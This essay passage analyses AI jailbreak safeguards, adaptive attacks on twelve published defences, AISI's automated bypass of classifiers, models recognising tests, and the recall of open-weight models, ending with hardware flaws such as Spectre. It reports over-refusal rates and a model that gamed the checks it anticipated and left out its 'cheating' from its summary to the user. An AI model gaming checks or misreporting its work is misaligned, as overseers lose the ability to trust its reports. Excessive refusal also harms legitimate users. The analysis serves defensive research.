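GPT-5.4 scored best in both misuse columns, but it wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about 1% of them and was slightly less safe in the misuse columns. A developer who tracked only misuse would have counted GPT-5.4 as an improvement and GPT-5.6 Sol as a regression.

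### What a clean result allows

Suppose the repaired model gives 3,000 acceptable answers in a row. Its failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%, because a model that fails once in a thousand tries has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of passing all 3,000. At that rate, a service that receives a million relevant requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures daily. The highest plausible failure rate after a clean run is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million clean tries.

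This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the requests people will send and that the grader catches every bad answer. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%. The grader is usually another model, which attackers can also fool.

An attacker sends unusual requests and needs only one to succeed. If a block works 99% of the time, the chance that it fails at least once in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance reaches about 50% after 69 attempts. Real attempts are seldom independent, though. If a filter always gives the same text the same score and blocks it once, it will block it all 300 times. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than 300 attempts.

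Monitoring lowers these odds. If the developer bans an account after five blocked attempts, each account has a 4.9% chance of success (1 − 0.99⁵), and the attacker needs 60 accounts to reach the same 95%. Opening 60 accounts takes effort, and 60 accounts sending similar requests are easier to notice than one. Bans are harder to apply when requests arrive through another company's product. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole product.

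The 95% figure also counts every failure as a success for the attacker, even if the leaked answer is wrong or available in any textbook. Some misuse requires many successes. OpenAI says that serious hacking with a model takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort rises exponentially if each one needs its own jailbreak. That is true if a single refusal ruins the attempt. With a 90% chance of getting through each exchange, an attacker would complete 50 in a row about once in 194 attempts, and 100 in a row about once in 38,000. But if the attacker can retry a refused step, 100 exchanges take only about 111 tries on average. A universal jailbreak removes most of the effort in either case, which is why OpenAI gives universal jailbreaks priority.

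### Twelve published defences

The best evidence on informed adversaries comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed collections of old attacks or automated attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power.

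| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the user's own request | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction found by automated search | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against known attacks | 96% |
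| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate detector around the model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Puts a separate detector around the model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Runs a check hidden from the attacker | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs a check hidden from the attacker | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

On the older fixed test, attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The automated attack usually succeeded against MELON even without details of its design. Most of MELON's remaining protection depended on secrecy and was lost when the attack used those details.

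Nasr and colleagues held an online attack competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and scenarios, at least one participant succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. A developer who tests a repair only with automated tools may therefore miss attacks that people would find.

The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also don't measure how hard each defence was to break, since Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave attackers large computing budgets and, for the detectors, feedback that included confidence scores. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. Their main point is that a test can show that a defence is broken, but the most it can show in a defence's favour is that determined attackers tried and failed.

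### The main classes of jailbreak since 2022

The earliest famous jailbreaks used role-play. CNAS describes "Do Anything Now", a prompt from the first months of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any forbidden request, whether about weapons, hacking or sexual content. In response, developers trained models to refuse such requests even when they came with a story or a character. That stopped the well-known prompts, but some of the attacks that defeated RPO in 2025 still used fictional framing.

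In 2023 researchers began using algorithms to search for text that would make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. The text often looked like gibberish, so a detector could flag it, and developers could also train models on examples of it. Both measures worked against the published strings. Circuit Breakers and RPO were more ambitious attempts to train or instruct a model to resist this kind of attack, but new searches defeated them almost every time.

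Another class of jailbreaks exploits differences between a model and its monitor. A strong model may understand a language or encoding that the smaller model checking its conversations does not. Developers can train a better monitor, or read the main model's activations, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-5.6 Sol. But a new main model may understand something else that the monitor misses, so the developer has to check for such differences at every release.

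Some attackers spread a request over a long conversation. Shortly before GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its older jailbreak test with one in which simulated attackers probe and adapt over many turns, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on this kind of test than GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to be an advance, because OpenAI found it significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

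Prompt injection has followed a similar course. Around the time of GPT-3.5, developers added short instructions telling models what to ignore, but attackers soon overrode them. Later defences marked off untrusted text (Spotlighting) or repeated the user's request after it (Prompt Sandwiching). These blocked the older attacks, but not attacks that made the malicious step look necessary for the user's task.

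Once developers put separate classifiers around their models, attackers had to defeat those too. Anthropic's classifiers held up for a year against almost everything paid testers tried. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated attack that defeated these classifiers.

### Why a class returns after a fix

A model learns when to refuse from a limited number of examples, but people can word a request in practically unlimited ways. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens. Nearly all are nonsense, but if even one in 10⁵⁰ meant something, 10⁵⁰ would remain. No training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to generalise to the rest. CNAS describes the result as an approximate boundary between requests the model refuses and requests it answers. More data can make the boundary more accurate, but the model will still misclassify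 some requests.

A fix changes how the model responds to the reported examples and to inputs like them. Ordinary users benefit even if the improvement is patchy, because their requests mostly resemble the training data, but attackers look for inputs the fix didn't cover. Nasr and colleagues point out that image-recognition researchers had already found that training on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Searching for new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

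The boundary is hardest to correct where a jailbreak relies on something users value. Novelists need models that can write villains, translators need models that handle many languages, and programmers need models that can work through a problem step by step over a long conversation. The impossibility results suggest that some failures will always remain, but these uses better explain why attackers keep returning to the same few classes of jailbreak.

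Weaknesses also transfer between models. Developers train on much of the same text with similar methods, so their models tend to make similar mistakes. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak on one model before trying it on another. In the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, different image models learned from the same faint patterns, which suggests why weaknesses transfer. Bans offer little protection against an attacker who searches for jailbreaks on a downloaded model, where nobody counts the failed attempts.

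More capable models are not much more resistant to attack. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in science scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI attributes resistance mainly to the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards.

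### How long AISI's testers need

AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but some took much longer than others. The *Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. For the earlier model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that produced answers about biological misuse. The later model took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak.

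That improvement was far from general. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the same model's safeguards against other forbidden requests could be much easier to bypass. In a talk the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said his team needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about five hours for others (*State of Jailbreaks*).

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes the automated attack on classifiers. People had tested Anthropic's system for more than 3,700 hours and found one fully successful attack. AISI's method beat it with about 660,000 queries, which cost roughly $330. On biological questions not used to develop the attack, the average score for detailed answers rose from 0% to 25.5%, and basic changes to the prompts raised it to 68%. A similar run against the input classifier for OpenAI's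 GPT-5 cost about $210 and reached 75.6%.

The low price doesn't include the months AISI spent developing the method, or the several weeks a researcher at a leading company needed to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The attack on OpenAI's classifier also ran on accounts that were exempt from bans. If half of 660,000 queries triggered a flag and the developer banned each account after 100 flags, an attacker would need 3,300 accounts. AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests. Improving the classifier alone may not stop a method that can search the new version for weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added measures against this particular attack.

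In April 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including long tasks in which the model used tools. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, and it reports that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and verified. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks, but AISI could not check the final safeguards because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration error.

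Three months later, AISI often needed only hours to jailbreak GPT-5.6 as well, and the jailbreaks seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. These times don't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour result, because that result concerned biology. AISI's testers also had more practice by then, and they had information about GPT-5.6's defences that outsiders would lack.

### The case for counting cost

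Defenders reply that every safeguard can be broken, and that safeguards should be judged by how much time, money and skill an attack takes. On this view, going from 10 minutes to seven hours is a success even though AISI got in both times. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Delay also helps because the public can use a new ability for defence before it becomes easy to misuse. OpenAI makes this argument about hacking. Its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets.

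Results from the newest models further support this case. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI is stricter with accounts it considers higher-risk. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get past Astra's own refusals, up from between two and three for GPT-5.6 Sol, and would still face the classifiers and the risk of a ban.

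Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence, like encryption, can be secure because breaking it takes too much computing. But they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of chips can break it in a day. A defence that takes seven hours to break may stop a curious teenager, but a criminal group can pay for a week of expert time.

The effort of finding a jailbreak helps protect a model, but sharing weakens that protection more than faster searching does. If 1,000 people copy a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the work comes to about 25 seconds each. The effort therefore protects best when the developer notices a jailbreak soon after its first use and blocks it before many people have it. OpenAI has a rapid-response team for this and continues to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release. Making attacks harder is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that anyone has removed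 the flaw.

### Models that recognise tests

All four tests assume that a model behaves the same way during testing as in ordinary use. In a review of more than 2,700 transcripts for its *Trends Report*, AISI found a few cases where models noticed a test and acted differently. None of the models reasoned openly about doing badly on purpose.

Apollo Research, a safety lab, measures how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in an alignment test, which checks whether the model acts as its developers intend. The share was 11.7% of samples for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex, 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5. In July 2026 Apollo reported 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The two GPT-5.5 figures are so far apart that the versions or the tests presumably differed, so only figures from the same set of results can safely be compared. Apollo also warns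 that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower figure may mean that it recognises tests less often or that it mentions them less often.

One of Apollo's tests gave GPT-5.5 a reason to answer badly on purpose, but it still got 99.6% right. That score is less reassuring than it would normally be, because the model's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 52% of those samples, compared with none without the incentive. Sometimes it correctly named the kind of test. GPT-5.6 Sol often guessed wrong about what was being tested, and in about 70% of samples from one test it completely misunderstood what Apollo was measuring.

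Models can also adjust to the checks they expect. When AISI set machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it anticipated. In its private reasoning it described its methods as cheating, but it often played them down or left them out of its summary for the user. Monitors that could read the reasoning caught far more of this behaviour than those that saw only the model's actions. A developer who checks a repair by reading only final answers could therefore miss behaviour that is plain in the reasoning.

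The evidence that models recognise tests is stronger than the evidence that they behave much better because of it. A model that believes it is in a test may behave worse, as Anthropic's models did in the security exercises that reached real companies. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability, so models don't always behave well in tests.

Even so, test results are weaker evidence that a fix worked if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises a share *s* of tests and always behaves well on those. Then only 3,000 × (1 − *s*) of 3,000 tries without a failure are evidence about ordinary use. If *s* is 16%, the highest plausible failure rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.12%, but if *s* is 90%, it rises to 1%. Nobody knows *s* for a current model, because its written reasoning shows only the cases where it mentions recognising a test.

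The repair itself can make this worse. If a developer trains on examples that look like the test prompts, the model may learn to behave well mainly on such prompts. The retrained GPT-4o in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments similarly looked repaired until a prompt resembled its bad training data. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the wider problem, adding that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider the findings on test recognition alongside the results.

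More realistic tests are harder for a model to recognize as tests. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI restarted records of its own staff's coding work partway through and used a simulator in place of outside tools. Another model asked to pick the real record from a pair was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agents that can explore their surroundings are harder to fool. In April 2026 AISI put one in a closed test environment, and it identified AISI by name despite the institute's precautions.

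OpenAI's Deployment Simulation replays real conversations instead of using artificial scenarios. With GPT-5.5, the rates of forbidden content in the replay were typically within a factor of 1.2 of those in actual use. But a replay provides little evidence about whether a jailbreak has been fixed, because ordinary conversations seldom contain jailbreaks, and a new one won't appear in them until someone has used it.

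## Dealing with open-weight copies that cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run copies on their own computers, and the developer can't roll back or withdraw those copies as it can a hosted model. It can publish a corrected version, but each person who holds a copy decides whether to switch. Perrigo writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026) that it is almost impossible to trace or destroy every copy of a dangerous model after its release.

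### How copies spread and change

Some people keep a downloaded model as it is. Others compress it, fine-tune it for their own task or merge it with another model, and many publish the result. Compression usually means storing each weight in fewer bits. A model with 4 billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the smaller version runs on cheaper machines. Merging can be as simple as averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same original.

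Google's Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, had passed 400 million downloads by April 2026, according to Google's *Gemma 4*. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) reports that by 20 August the total was over a billion and developers had published more than 100,000 variants. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* adds that the count leaves out copies built into Android and Chrome. The count also combines every version of Gemma, and one person or automated system can download the same file many times, so nobody knows how many working copies there are.

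A correction made for the original may not work on these variants. Suppose the developer's repair changes the weights from *w* to *w* + δ, and a customer's fine-tuned copy has the weights *w* + Δ. The customer could try adding δ to get *w* + Δ + δ, but the developer chose δ for *w* and has never tested it on the customer's copy. Averaging a corrected model with an uncorrected variant keeps only half of δ.

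Compression can also distort a repair. If a compressed model rounds each weight to the nearest 0.01, a correction of 0.002 leaves about four in five stored values unchanged and moves the rest by 0.01, five times the intended amount. The safest course for the owner of a variant is to start from the corrected original, repeat the fine-tuning or compression, and retest the result.

Nobody can recall open-source software either, and old releases of Django with known SQL injection flaws are still easy to find. But software has package managers, which install programs and check for new versions, and public advisories that list vulnerable releases. Zingg and colleagues point out that a program can also show intrusive warnings, or refuse to run until its user installs the patch. A file of weights can't do either. In 2024 Sidhpurwala and colleagues found no established process for deciding who owns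 a public model and who maintains it over its life.

### What remained after four withdrawals

Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The developers apologised and promised to run the test before releasing the model again (Teiss' *Microsoft pulls WizardLM-2 AI model due to missed toxicity testing*). OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, was already offering WizardLM-2 on its service and published toxicity results itself.

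In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, included child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, who wrote the report, said that legitimate platforms could stop offering such versions for download (Fortune (2023)). The model stayed on Hugging Face until Runway, which created it, removed it at the end of August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody had actively maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

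The model had more than 6 million downloads from Hugging Face in the month before its removal, which made it the most popular image generator there. After the removal, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, still offered it along with hundreds of derivatives (IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024)). Copies later returned to Hugging Face. In *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, the uploader ZXC172 gives legacy testing as a reason for preserving the model and mentions a copy with the same hash as Runway's file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so files with the same hash are identical.

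Google only partly withdrew its Gemma models in 2025. That autumn, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, with links to news stories that did not exist. On 31 October Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, because people who weren't developers were asking it factual questions there. VentureBeat reported that Google kept Gemma available through its API, and *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint* reported that the weights could still be downloaded.

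Blackburn replied that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications, so the flawed model "has not been contained". She also pointed out in her letter, included in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), that Gemini, Google's flagship hosted model, did not invent the accusation when asked the same question. She took this as proof that Google could have prevented the flaw. Gemini's response does show that a Google product could avoid the falsehood, but Google can add filters to Gemini and update them at any time, which it can't do for a downloaded copy of Gemma.

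In a later, similar case, Microsoft (2026) released Mage-Flow, an image model with 4 billion weights, on 22 July 2026 and then removed it from Hugging Face. An unaffiliated user who had saved the files by about 30 July re-uploaded them unchanged under the original licence (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*). The user does not say why Microsoft removed the model, and warns that the re-upload comes with no safety review or support. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the model repackaged for another program, including a compressed version.

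### Who would install a corrected version

Whether a corrected release helps depends on who suffers from the flaw.

| Flaw in a downloaded model | Who usually suffers | Does the person running it want the correction? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability to prompt injection | The operator and its customers | Yes |
| Confident falsehoods | Users, and people the answers defame | Usually, if the new version works as well |
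| Help with weapons or abusive images | Strangers | Not if they want that help |

A new version can therefore work much as a software patch does, though more slowly, unless the person running the model wants the flaw.

Stability AI released a corrected version of Stable Diffusion long before Runway removed version 1.5. In 2022 it removed sexual images from the training data for version 2.0. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, explained that an open model could not safely combine children with sexual content. Part of the user community protested, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Nearly two years later, the safer version had not displaced version 1.5, which was still getting 6 million downloads a month. Many of those users may have had harmless reasons to stay with the older model, because version 2.0 had changed in other ways as well.

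Filters don't secure open-weight copies, because someone who runs the model at home can leave them out. Safety training is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can remove it cheaply.

### What a developer can do before release

Because a developer cannot recall open weights after release, Zingg and colleagues argue that it must check the model's security beforehand, assuming that attackers will tamper with it. In practice, this means removing the model's refusals and testing the result. If that version gives dangerous help, so will the published one once somebody removes its refusals.

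Filtering the pretraining data is the most promising protection, and Zingg and colleagues list it as one of the few safeguards that still work once the weights are public. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 300 million tokens of retraining. For a model with 7 billion weights, that much retraining would take about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. One chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine hours, for about $18.

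Computing power therefore hardly limits an attacker. Finding the text is much harder, since 300 million tokens is roughly 2,000 long books. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection against people who already have the right documents. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. When Moonshot cut security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model lost only part of its hacking skill.

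Another approach, tamper-resistant training, tries to make the weights themselves hard to retrain. The developer simulates attacks during training and looks for weights *w* that minimise

*L*<sub>useful</sub>(*w*) − λ · average over attacks *a* of *L*<sub>harm</sub>(*a*(*w*)).

Here *a*(*w*) is the model after attack *a*, each *L* measures error on one kind of task, and λ sets how important resistance to attack is. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second rewards weights that still do badly at harmful tasks after someone has retrained them.

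Like ordinary adversarial training, this covers only the attacks in the simulation. An attacker can train for longer, use different data or choose another method. Tests so far have been discouraging. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them. The university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that they found holes in even the best protections available. Tamper resistance may still make attacks harder, as the hardened form of unlearning did, but a developer shouldn't release a dangerous model expecting it to hold.

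Staged release delays the irreversible step of publishing the weights. The developer first offers the model only through its own servers, then gives the weights to a few trusted testers, and finally publishes them. During the first stage, it can still withdraw the model completely. The delay is useful only if it is long enough to find flaws and the developer is willing to cancel publication. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Twelve days would be enough for testers to find an obvious jailbreak, but not for the company to repeat post-training and test the result.

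### Notices, flags and removals after release

After release, the developer can still notify the sites that host the model. A useful notice would identify the affected files by their hashes, describe what the flaw does and name the replacement. The hashes let a host find exact copies automatically, but changing a single weight changes the hash, so fine-tuned and compressed versions need another method. Hugging Face lists the base model for many uploads, so it could put a warning on every declared descendant. To find undeclared descendants, the host could compare weights directly, because a lightly fine-tuned model's weights stay close to the original's, while separately trained models have dissimilar weights.

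A warning on the model's page makes sense when a flaw mainly harms operators, because they want a correction and would miss the warning if the page were deleted. If the flaw mainly helps attackers, deleting the page makes more sense, since a warning could draw their attention to it.

Removal often moves a model instead of eliminating it. When Civitai banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment processors, its users organised to save them and uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, 404 Media found. Hosts can also be inconsistent. In July 2026, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In early October it took down one that its creator had marketed for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up without explaining the difference.

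Its policy prohibits models designed for attacks, and removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that it was designed for them. Security researchers and novelists also have reasons to want a model that refuses less. Still, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals being able to remove safeguards themselves and a site giving the result to everyone. Removing a model from the most popular site won't stop a skilled group, but it will stop some people who would have used whatever was easiest to find.

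### The case for open weights

The inability to recall open-weight copies also protects honest users. When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, it did not tell VentureBeat whether developers' existing projects there were safe, but anyone who ran Gemma on their own machine was unaffected. Zingg and colleagues make the same point about countries. The US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but no government can cut off a model that another country already holds and has the hardware to run. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power (*Media Monitor* (2026)).

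Open weights also let outsiders study flaws and try to repair them. Researchers tested ROME, AlphaEdit and most unlearning methods on models such as GPT-J and Llama 3 because they could change the weights directly. An operator who finds a flaw in an open model can fine-tune the model without waiting for its developer, whereas a customer of a hosted model can only report it. This advantage is smaller than it is for software because the repairs are unreliable and attackers can study the same weights.

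The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave this side its best example. The company first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Hugging Face, quoted by Willison). It finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). The chip maker Nvidia, which was organising an alliance of companies around open security tools, argued that defenders who can't inspect and run advanced AI themselves lose time when speed matters. Hosted developers could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance, but a company may not have applied before it is attacked.

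Supporters of open weights also argue that the risk of a release depends on how much it adds to what attackers can already do. If attackers can get the same help from another open model or a search engine, blocking the release takes a tool from honest users and protects almost nobody. This is a sound way to judge a single release, and Anthropic's severity scale treats capability gain similarly. But judging each release this way can overlook a large total increase in danger. If each of five releases is only 10% more dangerous than the one before, the last is 61% more dangerous than the starting point (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

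Testing could supply evidence on part of the disagreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he would not support a ban on open weights. Perrigo reports that Amodei wants the government to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. Such testing would be especially important for open models, because developers can withdraw and repair a hosted model that does badly but cannot recall an open one.

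### How long a fix to a closed model matters

An attacker who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can wait for an open model with the same ability. The wait depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones on general benchmarks. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published that October. Both estimates fall within the "less than one year" that Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) took from the International AI Safety Report.

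Suppose a new hosted model can carry out a kind of cyberattack that no earlier model could, and the developer needs *d* months to block the jailbreak that unlocks it. If open models catch up after *g* months, the fix denies attackers that ability for *g* − *d* months. For example, if open models take six and a half months to catch up and the fix takes one month, attackers are blocked for five and a half months. If both take three months, the fix comes too late to protect anyone from that attack, because open models can already carry it out.

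The safeguard still has some use after that, because closed models keep improving and a safeguard that stays effective continues to protect whatever abilities they have gained in the last *g* months. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, since it treats matching a benchmark as equivalent to giving attackers a working tool. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, could write working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that it complied with every harmful request in a separate test once its safety restrictions were gone. Anyone who downloads the model gains a serious ability, but an attacker would still need to find a target that had not installed the patches.

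Defenders can use the same months to protect the likely targets. Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies searching their own code with the strongest closed models may find and patch holes before attackers with open models can exploit them. Six months is long enough to patch most maintained software, since even the slow packages for the Django flaw arrived within weeks, but some computers can't be patched because the flaw is in the hardware. The delay helps less in biology because nobody can patch the human body, although companies that make DNA to order can use the time to improve their screening.

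## What unpatchable hardware flaws show

Chip makers faced unpatchable flaws long before AI developers did. A processor's circuits and some of the code inside it cannot be changed after it leaves the factory. In 1994 Intel offered to replace processors that made mistakes in division. In 2018 and 2019 researchers disclosed permanent flaws in the start-up code of games consoles and iPhones. Spectre, an attack disclosed in 2018, exploits the way fast processors save time, and researchers are still finding new forms of it.

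### The Pentium's faulty division table

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a faster method of division than earlier Intel chips. At each step, as in long division by hand, it gets the next digit of the answer, in this case from a table of 2,048 entries. A digit that is slightly off does no harm because later steps correct it. But five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0, which is too far off to correct. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the table by examining the chip's transistors under a microscope. It traces the bad entries to a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table should end, although Intel said a script had left them out.

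About one in 9 billion random divisions went wrong on the flawed Pentium, but the same divisions failed every time. In October 1994 Professor Nicely, a number theorist, found that three different Pentium computers got 1/824633702441 wrong. Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years, which implies that the user does about 900 divisions a day. IBM's analysis suggested that the error could affect customers every few days, and IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers.

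Intel had found the fault in its own tests in May and corrected the design. At first it replaced chips only for customers who could convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered replacements to everyone on 19 December. Intel's 1994 annual report records a pretax charge of $475 million for replacing and writing off the chips.

Customers lost nothing from the repair. Intel filled the five bad entries and all the unused ones with 2, which simplified the table and cut its circuit from 112 rows to 74. But the repair required new chips, because even the Pentium's microcode, the low-level program that carries out some of a processor's instructions, was permanent. The Pentium's 1995 successor, the Pentium Pro, had a small memory for up to 60 replacement microcode instructions. Intel designed this memory for testing, but after the division bug it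 also saw the value of repairing chips it had already sold.

### Start-up code in consoles and iPhones

The first code an iPhone runs when it starts is its boot ROM, a small program stored permanently in the processor. It helps ensure that the phone loads only software Apple has approved. Kate Temkin, a security researcher quoted by Kotaku Australia, explained that permanence is useful because if a manufacturer could change this code after sale, an attacker with a powerful enough exploit could also change it and bypass the checks. But permanence also means that any mistake in the code lasts as long as the chip.

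Temkin disclosed a flaw of this kind in the Nintendo Switch in April 2018. The mistake was in a chip made by Nvidia, and iPhone in Canada's *Security Researchers Find ‘Unpatchable’ Vulnerability in Nintendo Switch Consoles* put the number of vulnerable consoles at 14.8 million. According to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to devices, Nintendo could fix only consoles it had not yet made. The flaw let owners run software that Nintendo had not approved, so some of them did not want it fixed. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) noted that Nintendo might still be able to detect hacked consoles and lock them out of online play.

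In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an exploit for the boot ROM in iPhones from the 4S to the X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) reported that it affected hundreds of millions of devices. ("Jailbreak" means removing Apple's restrictions from a phone.) Hatleback, Dormann and Manion wrote in an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, a US group that handles vulnerability reports, that an attacker needs the device in hand and that restarting it undoes any changes. Without the owner's PIN or fingerprint, the attacker also can't read information protected by Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security system. Still, the only certain remedy was to replace the device with one that had a different chip.

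Checkm8 has gradually become less important as people replace their old iPhones. According to TechSpot, the iPhone 11 is the oldest iPhone that can run iOS 26, so none of the iPhones vulnerable to checkm8 can run it. But in June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, a boot ROM exploit that uses a different flaw in Apple's A12 and A13 chips, the two generations after those that checkm8 affects. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), devices with these chips will also remain permanently vulnerable. They include the iPhone 11, which Apple planned to keep supporting in iOS 27.

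### Spectre and the cost of guessing ahead

A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from memory. When a program reaches a decision that depends on data still on the way, waiting could take several hundred clock cycles. Processors therefore use a technique called speculative execution, in which the processor predicts which way the decision will go, usually from past decisions, and continues working. This saves time if the prediction is right, and if it is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the decision.

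*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that the work a processor does after a wrong guess can leave data in the cache, a small, fast memory. The processor reads cached data more quickly, so an attacker's program can measure reading times and infer secrets it has no permission to see. The weakness affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM in billions of devices. An operating-system patch that protected against Meltdown, a related flaw, did not stop Spectre. Kocher and colleagues considered any fix in software or microcode a stopgap.

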